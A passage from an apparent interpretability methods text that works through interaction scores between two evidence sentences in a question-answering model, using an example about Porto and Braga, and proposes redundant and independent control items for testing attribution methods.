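A model that joins A and B may still guess between Porto and Braga when A is missing. For such a model, the probability of "Porto" might be 0.9 with both sentences, 0.5 with B alone, and 0 with A alone or neither. The interaction is 0.9 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.4, which is smaller than it would be if the model gave no answer without A. The 0.5 is not evidence of a shortcut if the answer changes to "Braga" when A names Reen.

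The researcher would then compare each explanation's predictions for these runs with the model's actual answers, without using gold evidence. Scores of 0.4 for both A and B would wrongly predict that each sentence alone is half as useful as the pair. A positive interaction between A and B could correctly predict the results for the four subsets, but not the answer "Braga" after the name changes. An explanation that identifies the director's name as the link would predict both.

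The test should also include pairs of sentences that are not conjunctive, since a method that always reports a positive interaction would do well on conjunctive pairs. Redundant items would contain two sentences that each state the whole answer. Independent items could ask for two people's professions, with one sentence about each person. If the model handles the two halves of the question separately, any interaction that a method reports on the logarithmic scale is a false positive.
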